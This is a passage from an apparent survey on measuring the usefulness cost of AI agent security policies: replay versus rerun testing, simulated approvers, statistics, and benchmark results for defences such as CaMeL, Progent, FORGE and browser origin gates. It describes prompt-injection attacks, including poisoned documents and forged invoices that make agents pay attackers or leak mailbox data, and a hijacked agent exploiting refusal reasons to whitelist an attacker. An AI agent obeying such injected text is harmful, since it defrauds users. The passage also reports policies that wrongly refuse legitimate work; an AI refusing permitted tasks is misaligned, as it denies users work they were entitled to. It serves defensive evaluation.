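Hagverdiyev (2026) points out in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* that an agent run separately under two policies may try to delete a file under one and only read it under the other. The results then differ even if both policies would have treated the deletion identically. To avoid this, Hagverdiyev let each model read a poisoned document and recorded its next request. He then reset the environment and submitted the same request under four kinds of access rule.

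Five small models produced 2,054 requests that went beyond the user's task. With broad credentials, 1,649 of them were harmful actions that succeeded, and the rest failed for other reasons. The three stricter rules stopped all of them and denied no permitted request. However, the researcher had written the correct permissions for each task by hand, and a real deployment can't count on having correct permissions for every task.

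Replay stops being informative once the policy denies an action, because the agent then sees a different response and may choose a different next step. Hagverdiyev therefore let each model make one new decision after each denial and reported those results separately. Depending on the model, between 54% and 100% of the new decisions were safe. But "safe" included doing nothing further, so these figures don't show how many tasks the agents would have completed.

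Xu and colleagues faced the same limit. Nobody was available to answer their agents' confirmation prompts, so the software approved every one. For the policy based on the user's original request, they then changed every approval in the recorded runs to a refusal and recalculated the scores. Completion fell by between 0.04 and 5.75 percentage points, depending on the model.

They describe the recalculated completion rates as a lower bound, because the agents had no chance to replan during the replay. However, a replay can also overcount completions, because it keeps every later action in the record, including those that depended on the blocked one. In the invoice errand, if the approver refused to let the agent sign in to the payment site, the replay would remove the sign-in but still count the recorded payment. The real completion rate could therefore be higher or lower than the recalculated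 one.

Two other designs lie between replay and a full rerun. *ActPlane* (2026) describes replaying a recorded run up to the point of enforcement and then letting the agent continue for up to five more steps. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), which studies the notes that agents write for their successors, restores a saved state and runs the agent from there four times under each condition. For a permission policy, the second method would start every run just before the first denial and let the agent replan, which would show how much its recovery varies. This takes less compute than repeating whole tasks, but it misses any effect of the policy on the agent's earlier plans.

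Replay works well for comparing rules, such as checking which of two allowlists would have blocked more of last month's legitimate actions. But the tester needs reruns to estimate how many tasks will no longer get done.

### Choosing who answers the prompts

Most tests have no human approver, so the tester has to simulate one. The simulated approver can approve every request, deny every request, always decide correctly, or make mistakes at a set rate. This choice can change a policy's score as much as the policy itself does.

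In the ten-task example from the previous section, eight tasks were solvable. Together they needed 9 approvals under the policy and 19 when the agent asked every time. Suppose the approver wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate requests and wrongly approves 20% of dangerous ones, and any refusal ends the task. A task that needs v approvals then has a 0.95ᵛ chance of getting them all.

| Approver | Completion under the policy | Completion when asking every time | Dangerous action that triggers a prompt |
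|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 80% | 80% | Goes ahead |
| Always no | 40% | 0% | Stopped |
| Ideal | 80% | 80% | Stopped |
| Error-prone | 76% | 71% | Goes ahead one time in five |

An approver who always says yes gives the highest completion rate, but the prompts then provide no protection. One who always says no gives the best security the prompts can provide, but the completion rate falls to that of an agent running unattended, with nobody to approve its requests. The ideal approver achieves the better figure from each, so it is useful as an upper limit but predicts real results poorly. Only the error-prone approver shows that more frequent prompts also cause more tasks to fail, because each extra prompt is another chance for a mistaken refusal.

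Xu and colleagues found the same pattern. Under the policy based on the user's original request, teams running GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.5% of tasks when the software approved every prompt and 87.8% in the replay that refused every prompt. Teams running DeepSeek V4 Flash completed almost as many tasks in that replay as they had with every prompt approved, while the share of tasks with a reserved action fell from 5.15% to 0.02%. Nearly all the DeepSeek approvals that affected the score were for actions a careful person should have refused, whereas many of Sol's were for work the user wanted.

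A tester with limited time should run at least the always-no and ideal versions, and add an error-prone version if data on real reviewers are available.

### Judging whether the difference is real

Suppose a tester runs AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks once without a policy and once with it. Five tasks succeed only without the policy, and none succeed only with it. An exact McNemar test, which is designed for paired results like these, ignores the tasks that came out the same both times. If the policy made no difference, each remaining task would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The chance of a result at least this lopsided in either direction is:

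p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05, so five losses fall short. Six losses and no gains would be significant, with p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. The p-value also depends on the number of gains. If the agent lost ten tasks and gained five, the net loss would still be five, but p would be about 0.30.

When the agent has lost five tasks, a result of "no significant difference" does not show that the policy does not reduce usefulness. The agent lost 5% of its tasks, and with so few tasks the true loss could plausibly be as high as 10.5%, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound. The test also has little power to detect a loss of this size. If a policy stopped one task in twenty and never helped with any, a single comparison on 97 tasks would reach significance only about 36% of the time.

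To show that a policy costs little, the tester has to reverse the question. Before running anything, they choose an equivalence margin, which is the largest loss they would regard as unimportant. They can claim that the policy's cost is negligible only if the results rule out a larger loss. For 97 tasks with no gains, the 95% upper bounds are:

| Tasks lost | Observed loss | Losses above this are ruled out |
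|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 10.5% |

With a margin of five percentage points, the policy passes if it loses at most one task. This test is too small for a one-point margin, because ruling out a loss above 1% takes about 300 tasks with no losses.

*Deny Without Disabling* used a margin of ten percentage points to test whether false claims of authority in untrusted text changed what the system carried out, and the estimated effect fell within that margin. The same margin would be too loose for usefulness, because a policy could lose almost one task in ten and still pass. In the same experiment, the agents completed 113 of 128 authorized disclosures, or 88%, and missed the 90% target the researchers had set beforehand.

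In 68,970 matched pairs of runs, Uchibeke found that agents requested payments almost equally often with and without the check, with a difference of 0.08 percentage points, but was careful not to claim that the two conditions were equivalent. In 581 pairs, the agent requested a payment only without the check, and in 639, only with it. With one run per condition, we can't tell whether the check changed what the agents did in some of those pairs or the models simply produced different output the second time.

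All of these calculations treat tasks as independent, but repeated runs of one task are not. Running 97 tasks five times gives 485 results from only 97 tasks, so the tester should average the repeats for each task before comparing. Results from different tasks or sessions can also be related. In Uchibeke's study, two of the 790 competition sessions behind the restricted settings produced half of the 140 forbidden transfers, so he calculated his margins of error by resampling whole sessions. Similarly, ten invoices from one supplier may all fail because one entry is missing from an allowlist. A tester who counts them as ten separate failures will be far too confident about how often the policy interferes with work.

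## Measuring default denial and allowlists

AgentDojo, the benchmark that Kolluri and colleagues used for their four designs, is also the usual test for policies that refuse tool calls by default. It has 97 ordinary tasks: 40 in office software, 21 in a team chat modelled on Slack, 20 in travel and 16 in banking. For security tests, researchers pair these tasks with attackers' goals, which gives 949 combinations. Most tasks are short, and *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) puts the average at 3.5 steps, with about 20 tools available.

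### How three defences decide what to allow

A single fixed allowlist works poorly for these tasks. If one user wants to pay a bill and another only wants to see last month's spending, a list broad enough for both would let an attacker trigger a payment during the second task. Progent, DRIFT and CaMeL therefore determine each task's permissions from the user's request, which an attacker can't edit.

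Progent uses a language model to turn the request into privilege rules for which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. Ordinary code then checks every call against the rules, and the model can update them as the work proceeds. For the invoice errand, the rules could allow the agent to read the email and make a payment, but they couldn't specify the payee, because the user didn't name one. If the model adds the payee after the agent has opened the email, the new rule is based on text that a fraudster may have written.

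In DRIFT, a language model plans the task before the agent reads any outside content. The plan lists the tools the task should need, in order, and sets limits on the data they may handle. At each step, a model checks the agent's next action against the plan and can accept some departures. For the invoice, the plan would be to read the email, pay, save the receipt and post it. If the bank then emails a security code, the agent has to go back to the inbox, which the plan didn't include.

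CaMeL uses two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. The other reads untrusted content and extracts values from it, such as an account number, but can't call any tools. Software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against policies written for that application. Text hidden in an emailed invoice can't add a step to the program, but the payee's account number still comes from the email. A policy that requires a trusted source for payees would therefore block payment of every such invoice. Without that requirement, the agent would pay the forged ones too.

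### What the three defences cost on AgentDojo

The most useful comparison comes from *AutoDojo*, which tested all three defences on the same tasks with five models. The researchers left out the office tasks, because their long documents defeated the agents too often, so the results cover 57 tasks. These are the clean completion rates:

| Model | No defence | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
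| GPT-4o mini | 66.7% | 63.2% | 49.1% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% | 73.7% | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 57.9% | 66.7% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 78.9% | 59.6% | 38.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 63.2% | 45.6% | 40.4% |

The paper's summary says that Progent reduced usefulness by up to 7 points and DRIFT by 18 to 25. These figures fit the models in its main discussion fairly well, except that DRIFT increased usefulness by 3.5 points with Gemini. The full results vary more. With DeepSeek, Progent reduced usefulness by almost 11 points and DRIFT by almost 30. CaMeL reduced it by between 25 and 51 points, the largest reduction of the ten defences in the study on four of the five models.

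Each figure comes from a single run of 57 tasks, so one task is worth 1.8 points. Progent's losses amount to two, two, three, six and four tasks, and some of that could be luck. PromptGuard, a filter in the same study that deletes sentences resembling an attack, appeared to raise GPT-5.4 mini's completion by 7 points, or four tasks, in runs with no attack. Such a filter has no obvious way to make an agent better at its job, so the gain is probably noise, and it is as large as Progent's loss on Claude Haiku. Progent's true loss on these tasks may be small, but the data are too noisy to measure it precisely. CaMeL's losses of 14 to 29 tasks are too large to dismiss as noise, as are DRIFT's on four of the models.

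DeepSeek completed the most tasks without a defence and lost the most under all three defences. A more capable agent has more completed tasks to lose when a policy rules out a whole class of actions. Progent and DRIFT were also limited because the researchers followed the original designs and used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to write the rules and plans for every agent. A newer model might write better ones.

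The study uses the older baseline discussed earlier, so the table shows what someone who now runs an agent in bypass mode would lose by switching to one of these defences and leaving the agent unattended.

CaMeL lost many more tasks in some kinds of work than in others. With Claude Haiku, it completed 11 of the 20 travel tasks, as many as the undefended agent, but its score on the 21 chat tasks fell from 20 to 5. With GPT-5.4 mini, it lost nothing in travel but fell from 20 to 9 in chat. *AutoDojo* classifies 13 of the 20 travel tasks as ones where the user specified everything the agent needed to know. It classifies none of the chat tasks that way, because the agent had to find a recipient, an address or even its instructions in a message or on a web page. A defence that distrusts outside content should reduce the agent's score most on tasks like these. But CaMeL also lost travel tasks with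 the other three models, so some of its losses must have other causes.

These results are much worse than those CaMeL's developers reported in 2025. According to Ma and colleagues, the developers found that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with almost no successful attacks. Ma and colleagues also put its extra token use at 2.8 times. The newer study used different and mostly smaller models, and it skipped the office tasks, which may suit CaMeL. When Ma and colleagues ran CaMeL with the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, it completed 74% of attacked office runs, compared with 65% for the undefended agent. With MiniMax-M2.7, it completed 43%, compared with 83% undefended. The 2025 figure is best read as CaMeL's performance with a model that could write its programs well.

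The defences did stop attacks. The researchers repeatedly rewrote the injected text to make it as effective as possible, and these attacks succeeded in 52.4% of attempts against GPT-4o mini with no defence, 7.7% with Progent, 6.4% with DRIFT and none with CaMeL. Against Claude Haiku, only 1.8% succeeded with no defence. CaMeL reduced that to 0.5% but lowered task completion by 30 percentage points. Whether that reduction justifies the lost completions depends on what a successful attack could do, but the same policy is clearly a much worse trade-off for a model that already resists most attacks.

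### Open-ended tasks

AgentDojo is an easy test for defences that plan ahead, because by Li and colleagues' count only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing something new. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such a change, covering shopping, managing code on GitHub and everyday errands. The average task takes 7.1 steps across about three applications, with 33 tools available. Every task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a bank might tell the agent to verify any transfer above $500 with a code it has just emailed, or GitHub might reject an upload until the agent has downloaded the latest version.

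A defence called Tool Filter looks at the user's request, keeps the tools the task seems to need and removes the rest, so it is close to an ordinary allowlist written for one task. This works well on AgentDojo, but on the new tasks it cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate from 71.7% to zero and GPT-5.1's from 61.7% to 1.7%. The filter kept removing tools that looked irrelevant at the start but turned out to be essential later.

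The other defences also lowered completion with GPT-4o, from 53.3% to 30.0% under DRIFT and 6.7% under Progent. Li and colleagues attribute DRIFT's drop to its dependence on its first plan. Progent had trouble choosing the right permissions among so many tools, and its mistakes built up until it blocked almost every useful action. This fits Ma and colleagues' account that Progent tightens its rules during a task but needs the user's approval to loosen them.

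CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any model. Li and colleagues attribute this to CaMeL writing its program before it has seen anything. Setup may also have contributed, because CaMeL needs detailed policies for each application, which *AutoDojo* gives as the reason for not testing it on these tasks. The result is good evidence that a company shouldn't install CaMeL in this form for this kind of work, but weaker evidence about what a carefully configured version could do.

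*AutoDojo* lets us compare short and open-ended tasks with the same two models. The table gives the number of tasks completed, out of 57 on AgentDojo and 60 on AgentDyn. It includes ROPE, a newer defence that tracks where sensitive arguments such as a payee came from and blocks the call if the value came from untrusted content. ROPE doesn't choose the tools in advance.

| Defence | GPT-4o mini, AgentDojo | GPT-4o mini, AgentDyn | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentDyn |
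|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 28 | 36 | 22 |
| Progent | 36 | 4 | 33 | 1 |
| DRIFT | 28 | 11 | 38 | 11 |
| ROPE | 34 | 26 | 34 | 15 |

Undefended agents complete a smaller share of the open-ended tasks, so it is fairer to measure each loss relative to what they completed without a defense. Measured this way, Progent reduced the number of tasks GPT-4o mini completed by 5% on AgentDojo and 86% on AgentDyn. Testing on AgentDojo alone would have greatly understated the loss. ROPE caused a much smaller loss, at least with GPT-4o mini, which suggests that much of the loss comes from fixing the tools or the plan too early. However, the lead researcher on *AutoDojo* also led the work on ROPE, and three members of the team also worked on AgentDyn, so an independent test would be useful.

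MetaPermit, the system that Ma and colleagues propose, also lost much more completion on the open-ended tasks. For each call, a language model answers five fixed questions, such as whether the tool serves the user's goal and whether the request justifies the arguments. A short list of rules turns the answers into a decision and denies anything the rules don't cover. With MiniMax-M2.7, completion under attack dropped from 72.0% to 69.4% on AgentDojo, and from about 47% to 28% on the open-ended AgentDyn. When the researchers submitted each of 50 requests 20 times, MetaPermit's verdict stayed the same for only 42% of them. A policy that relies on a language model can refuse a task in one run and allow it in the next, which is one more reason to repeat the runs.

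Li and colleagues told their agents to finish every task without asking for confirmation, since agents that stopped to ask would have scored badly. Their figures therefore apply to unattended agents. The benchmark was also designed to make advance planning difficult, and a company whose agents mostly repeat the same few jobs would see a loss of usefulness closer to that on AgentDojo.

### When denials help the agent finish

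Stricter rules don't always reduce task completion. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested their checker, FORGE, which checks each proposed action against rules written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. They used τ²-Bench, where an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers and must follow company policies. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had the policies in their instructions with or without FORGE. With FORGE enforcing the policies, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks.

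The likely reason is that an agent fails a τ²-Bench task if it does something the company forbids. One airline rule blocks a cancellation when the customer's reason doesn't qualify. Another blocks a booking that includes bags the customer never asked for. When the checker blocks a booking that would have failed the task, the agent receives an explanation and can still get the booking right.

Averaging over all tasks dilutes FORGE's effect, because FORGE can change the outcome only in tasks where it denies a call. It denied at least one call in 33 of the 50 airline tasks and 72 of the 114 retail tasks. If the other tasks were unaffected, the overall gains imply a rise of about 10 points in the airline tasks with a denial (6.8 × 50 ÷ 33) and a little under 2 points in the retail tasks with one.

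Splitting the tasks this way is good practice for any policy, provided the tester still compares each group with and without the policy. In tasks with denials, the agent tried something questionable, so these tasks tend to be harder. A lower success rate than in the other tasks therefore wouldn't show that the denials did harm. The tasks with no denials serve as a control. If their success rate differs between runs with and without the policy, the difference is probably noise, and a similar difference in the tasks with denials is only weak evidence that the policy had an effect.

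The customer-service result provides little evidence about default denial because the sample airline rules prohibit actions under stated conditions. They don't refuse an action just because no rule lists it. The gain may also depend on the agent's ability to recover from a refusal. Sankar and colleagues used smaller models on similar work and found that completion fell slightly with a guard in place.

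In FORGE's AgentDojo tests, by contrast, adding rules reduced task completion. Palumbo and colleagues started with an agent whose only defence was a repeated reminder of the user's request. It completed 83.7% of clean tasks, and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. They then added rules about provenance, meaning which earlier messages and tool results could have influenced an action. Attack success fell to 0.9%, and clean completion to 62.5%. With a stricter information-flow policy, security was about the same, but the agent completed only 33.2% of the tasks.

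The same checker raised completion by 7 points in one setting and cut it by 21 in another. The airline rules describe what the company wants done, so an action that breaks them is nearly always a mistake. The provenance rules treat the influence of outside content as a warning sign, but most of what users want on AgentDojo depends on outside content. As in the information-flow designs described earlier, one untrusted web page also makes every later step suspect.

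With FORGE, the median run took about 6% longer on AgentDojo and less than 7% longer on τ²-Bench. In another test, on a team of agents that assess drug safety, run time rose by about 20%, partly because the agents needed more exchanges with the model after FORGE blocked something.

### Why policies refuse legitimate work

To make a policy refuse fewer legitimate actions, a tester has to know why it refused each one. In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete account, explaining each of the few mistakes their policy made. They placed a gateway with two rules between the agent and its tools in AgentDojo. Any destination for a message, payment or booking had to appear in the user's request or in the organization's directory. For risky actions, such as deleting a file or changing a password, the request also had to contain a matching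 word.

The gateway allowed every necessary call in 91 of the 97 tasks. Five of the six exceptions were team chat tasks in which the user asked the agent to invite someone whose email address appeared only on a web page. The sixth was a banking task in which the user's request to change a scheduled payment used words the rule didn't recognize. The gateway also blocked 523 of the 588 attack attempts that the researchers could check.

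This test replays AgentDojo's model solutions, so it shows that the rules are compatible with those solutions, but a live agent might still fail. The directory also made the test easier, because Ali and colleagues built it from the simulated accounts and files as they stood before any attack. In 12 of the 16 banking tasks, the payment details or the whole instruction come from content other than the user's request. The gateway still allowed 15 of the 16 tasks, so the directory must have held the payees that users didn't name. A real company's directory wouldn't include a supplier the company has never paid.

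*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of a different kind of false denial. The system it describes checks recorded runs afterwards and compensates users when an agent has broken a rule. It doesn't block anything, but a false alarm would usually be a false denial if the same rule were applied before the tool call. On 298 runs with no violation, the system raised 22 false alarms. In 15 of them, the information that made the action legitimate appeared only in ordinary prose. For example, one user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and typed her address into the request. The rule checked only a structured list of recipients, which didn't include her, and flagged the email.

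The other seven false alarms came from rules with more than one reasonable reading. One rule required the agent to read a document before sharing it outside the company, and the agent had shared a document that the user had explicitly told it to share. Whether that was a false alarm is debatable. Three language models labeled which runs broke the rules in that test's workplace tasks, and their majority label matched the human reviewers' judgment on 24 of the 30 runs that both examined.

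These cases all appear in a log as denied calls, but they need different remedies. The wife's address is in the user's own request, so software can extract it, or the agent can ask the user to confirm it in a form that a rule can use. This doesn't help an attacker, because an attacker can't write the user's request. Ali and colleagues' gateway would have accepted her address for this reason.

Hua and colleagues tried the second remedy on customer-service tasks by giving the agent a tool that asks for permission and records the answer as data. Their rules could then detect violations in 164 of 274 bad runs, up from 49, while false alarms stayed at 1 in 53. This shows that rules can detect many more violations without refusing more legitimate work. The experiment doesn't show that structured permission prevents false alarms, because there were almost none before the change.

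An address that appears only on a web page is harder to handle. The user authorized the invitation but relied on the page for the address, and a rule that accepts the real address from that page will also accept a false one that an attacker has put there. In *AutoDojo*'s classification, 40 of the 57 tasks depend on content like this for the action or some of its details, so a policy can't treat such cases as rare exceptions.

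AgentDyn adds legitimate steps that nobody could foresee, such as fetching a security code. The remedy is often to allow more read-only tools, since reading the inbox can't move money. But each extra message the agent reads may contain an injection or private data.

In the invoice errand, too, the payee and amount appear only in the email. The table shows what happens to five invoices under a policy that allows the payment tool and under one that also requires the exact account to be on a list of approved payees.

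| Invoice | Payment tool allowed | Approved account required |
|---|---|---|
| Known supplier, usual account | Paid | Paid |
| New supplier | Paid | Refused wrongly |
| Known supplier with a new account | Paid | Refused wrongly |
| Forgery naming the fraudster's account | Paid wrongly | Refused |
| Known supplier billing for work it never did | Paid wrongly | Paid wrongly |

The list of accounts can't catch the last invoice because its destination is acceptable. Ali and colleagues found the same weakness in their gateway. Most of the attacks it missed used acceptable destinations, including one in which the agent sent a phishing link to a real coworker.

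How often the allowlist blocks legitimate payments depends on who maintains it and when. Suppose that out of every 100 legitimate invoices, six come from new suppliers and four from suppliers that have changed banks. The policy then wrongly refuses 10% of legitimate payments. If the accounts department adds each new supplier when it signs the contract, the rate drops to 4%, but this takes some staff time that no benchmark records. The test should use the list as it would stand on an ordinary working day, because a complete list would cause almost no wrong refusals and an empty one would block every payment.

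Letting the agent add missing payees itself would remove the remaining refusals, but it would also undo the protection. The gateway returns a reason with each refusal. Ali and colleagues warn that a hijacked agent could use that reason to get the attacker's address added to the directory, and the gateway would then approve the next payment to it.

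## Measuring origin gating in browser agents

An allowlist of tools gives little control over a browser agent, which does nearly everything by clicking, typing and opening pages. The same click tool can follow a link or delete an account. Designers therefore often write rules about which websites the agent may read or act on, borrowing the idea from a rule browsers already enforce on web pages.

### The same-origin policy and the agent's way round it

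The same-origin policy stops a script on one web page from reading data that belongs to a page with a different origin. The policy dates to 1995, according to the University of Washington.

The browser treats two pages as having the same origin only if their scheme, host and port all match. For example, `http://www.example.com` has a different origin from `https://www.example.com`, `http://example.com` and `http://www.example.com:8080`.

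The browser's same-origin policy restricts scripts but not users. A user can copy an account number from an email and paste it into a bank's website because the browser treats this as the user's decision. An agent does the same copying automatically when it reads the email, keeps the text in its working history and types the number into the payment site. The browser doesn't block this because no script has accessed one page from another. If the payment page contains a prompt injection, the injected text can make the agent hand over data from the mailbox, which the policy would have prevented a script from taking.

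In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how seven browsers with built-in or add-on agents handled content from other origins in January and February 2026. When asked about a page, four of them (ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet) read embedded frames from other origins. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out a complete cross-origin data theft on Atlas. On the other three, they found the conditions for such an attack but no injection that worked.

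The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox ignored embedded frames even when the frames came from the same origin as the page, which is stricter than the policy requires. They also didn't type into pages, even when the user asked them to. The safest browsers in the test were therefore the ones whose agents could do the least, but the researchers tested individual abilities on small pages and didn't measure how many tasks each agent could complete.

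### Two designs for a gate

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a very strict gate. The browser keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation. While the list is empty, the agent can make requests freely. Once the list contains one origin, the agent can contact only that origin. With two or more, it can make no requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model. A web search returns content from many sources, so the agent can search only while the list is empty.

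This rule would end the invoice errand after the first step, because once the agent has read the email, it can contact only the mail service. The security company that proposed the rule says that it still allows valid work on a single origin and that the proposal needs further research.

Google's design for Chrome, called Agent Origin Sets, lets an agent work across several sites if each one is relevant to the task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes how it should work:

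1. The planning model proposes an origin that it needs for the user's task.
2. A separate gating function, which never sees untrusted web content, decides whether the origin is relevant.
3. Chrome adds a relevant origin to one of two sets for that session. The agent can read from read-only origins, and can also click and type on read-writable ones.
4. Chrome withholds everything else from the model, including embedded frames such as advertisements.
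5. If the agent wants to open a new origin, or a page redirects to one by itself, a reviewing model checks its relevance first.
6. If the model composes a web address itself, Chrome allows it only if it is a known public address, because an invented address could carry private data to whoever runs the site.

In the invoice errand, the agent could have read-only access to the mail service and read-write access to the payment site and tracker. It could then move data from the email to the payment site without another origin check. Chrome would still require separate confirmation before a payment.

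A payment processor that the user has never mentioned is a difficult case. The only evidence that it is relevant may be a link in the email, which the gating function has no access to. Keeping untrusted content away from the gate protects it from attackers, but also removes the information that would justify allowing a legitimate but unexpected site. CaMeL had the same problem with tasks whose details appeared only in a message.

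The first version of Chrome's gate tracked only the read-writable set. Parker doesn't report how many tasks the gate stops or how often it refuses a legitimate site. Neither does *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), Google's later description of the same protections for business customers. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found it unclear how Chrome decides what is relevant.

The source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Chrome is based, contains a "dark launch" setting that could measure this. When it is on, the browser sends each new origin to a server for a decision but only logs the answer, so Google could count likely refusals during real browsing without stopping anyone. Such a count would have the same limits as a replay.

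In one undated version of the Chromium code, navigation gating is on by default, but the check on new origins is off. These defaults may differ from what Chrome users get. Another setting bases the check on the site, which groups related hosts, rather than the exact origin. This would reduce refusals when a company runs its mail and calendar on different hosts, but it would also remove the barrier between them.

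### SOPGuard's completion scores

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) reported the first detailed measurements of an origin gate. Their system, SOPGuard, runs inside BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent. SOPGuard lets the agent read any site but asks the user before the agent types one site's data into another.

When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text and labels it with the page's origin. When the agent produces new text, such as a summary or an average, SOPGuard asks the model which stored items it used, and the new text gets all their labels. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, a pop-up shows the origins involved and the user approves or denies the action.

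The system could assign labels without querying the model by giving every new piece of text the label of every origin visited so far. That would cause many needless prompts. For example, an agent that checked a bank balance and then answered a question on a forum would trigger a prompt even if its answer used only text from the forum.

Wang and colleagues tested the model's labels on material from two to ten origins, scoring the overlap between predicted and correct labels from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955. However, an attacker may be able to influence the model that assigns the labels. In tests designed to exploit this, automatically refined attacks caused slightly more leaks than before.

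SOPGuard reduced leaks to zero in the main tests on SOPBench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues built for data moving between origins. They also tried five detectors that look for planted instructions in a page. One of them, WebSentinel, caught almost every poisoned page but wrongly flagged 6% to 44% of clean ones, depending on the type of site. Blocking every flagged page instead of gating would make the browser much less useful.

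To measure usefulness, Wang and colleagues ran BrowserOS five times with SOPGuard and five times without it on four benchmarks. Each cell in this table gives the average score without SOPGuard, followed by the score with it:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 mini | o3 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 17.5% → 17.5% | 27.8% → 27.2% | 32.8% → 32.4% |
| WebArena-Infinity Hard | 16.0% → 16.4% | 40.0% → 41.2% | 22.0% → 21.2% |
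| REAL | 15.6% → 15.6% | 53.4% → 52.8% | 15.6% → 16.7% |
| SOPBench, ordinary tasks | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that SOPGuard doesn't reduce usefulness. Non-significance alone can't establish that, but limits calculated from the reported p-values and standard deviations rule out a loss of more than about three percentage points for each model and benchmark (at the one-sided 95% level). That is reassuring for o3, which completes about half of REAL. But GPT-5.4 mini completes only 15.6% of it, so losing three points would mean losing nearly a fifth of its successful work. These limits cover only random variation on the same tasks, so they don't apply to other kinds of work.

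SOPGuard made runs 2.07% to 5.79% longer, a statistically significant increase. It added 1.2 to 4.6 seconds to the average task.

The scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often SOPGuard requested confirmation and who answered. Wang and colleagues report neither for these runs, nor do they report how many tasks required data to move between origins. The delays were short even though they include the time the model spent assigning labels. A person needs several seconds to read a pop-up and decide, so either few tasks triggered a prompt or something answered the prompts almost immediately.

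The evidence for SOPBench is better. Wang and colleagues observed no data moving between sites when the agent visited two in turn and neither contained an attack. Probably no data moved between sites in SOPBench's 100 ordinary tasks either, in which case a gate on such movement had nothing to block.

### How a test can make gating look free

Suppose a gate blocks every transfer between origins and nobody is available to approve one. If an agent could otherwise complete every task, its completion rate falls by the share of tasks that need such a transfer. The same policy therefore causes no loss on a benchmark without such tasks, a loss of 10 percentage points if 10% of tasks need a transfer, and a loss of 39 points if 39% do. The measured loss depends entirely on which tasks the tester chose.

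An approver who accepts every transfer also hides the loss of usefulness, because the loss then consists entirely of interruptions. A fair test therefore needs to include legitimate transfers and report both the number of prompts and the completion rate when nobody answers them.

Legitimate transfers between sites are easy to find. As an example of what an agent must do, Parker describes collecting ingredients on one site and filling a shopping cart on another. Berschadski describes an agent that scans public profiles on a networking site and creates candidate files in a recruiter's tracking system. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reports that Google promoted the feature for comparing prices on airline and hotel websites. Comparing prices may require only reading, but the other two tasks require the agent to carry information from one site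 to another.

### SPIDES and MicroNet

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MicroNet, a benchmark that includes this kind of work. It has 28 linked websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. Of its 56 ordinary tasks, 34 stay within one origin and 22 require information to cross between origins, which gives the 39% in the example above. The researchers chose this proportion, so it isn't an estimate of how people use browser agents.

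MicroNet also has 56 attacks. The attacker may run a whole website, post a message or review on a trusted site, or control a frame embedded in another site's page. In half of the attacks, the attacker tries to leak data. In the other half, the attacker tries to make the agent take an unauthorized action, such as a purchase.

SPIDES, released with the benchmark in October 2026, is a defence that applies information-flow control to individual parts of a web page. Several of its developers also worked on Prudentia and Flowsh, and it uses similar labels. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust. Those operators then mark which parts of their pages they vouch for and who may read each part. On a shop's page, the product name might be trusted and public, a customer review untrusted, and a saved card number readable only by the user and the shop.

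As in Fides, the agent sees placeholders for the review and the card number, and its context becomes untrusted if it asks to read the review.

SPIDES then applies two rules:

- Clicks, navigation and form submissions on a trusted site go ahead only if no untrusted content influenced them. The user may have an account there, so any of these actions could spend money or delete something.
- Typing without submitting, and any action on an untrusted site, can go ahead in either of two cases: nothing untrusted influenced the action, or the receiving site is allowed to read all the data involved.

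SPIDES prompts the user when an action fails its rule. Tools that run arbitrary code always fail their rule. The agent can carry private data to another site without a prompt if the decision to do so came only from the user's request and other trusted content.

The researchers tested five models, repeating every task five times. The table gives average completion rates, calculated from the results that Zverev and colleagues report for two groups of tasks:

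| Model | No defence | SOPGuard | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 93% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 86% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 58% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 66% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 90% | 82% |

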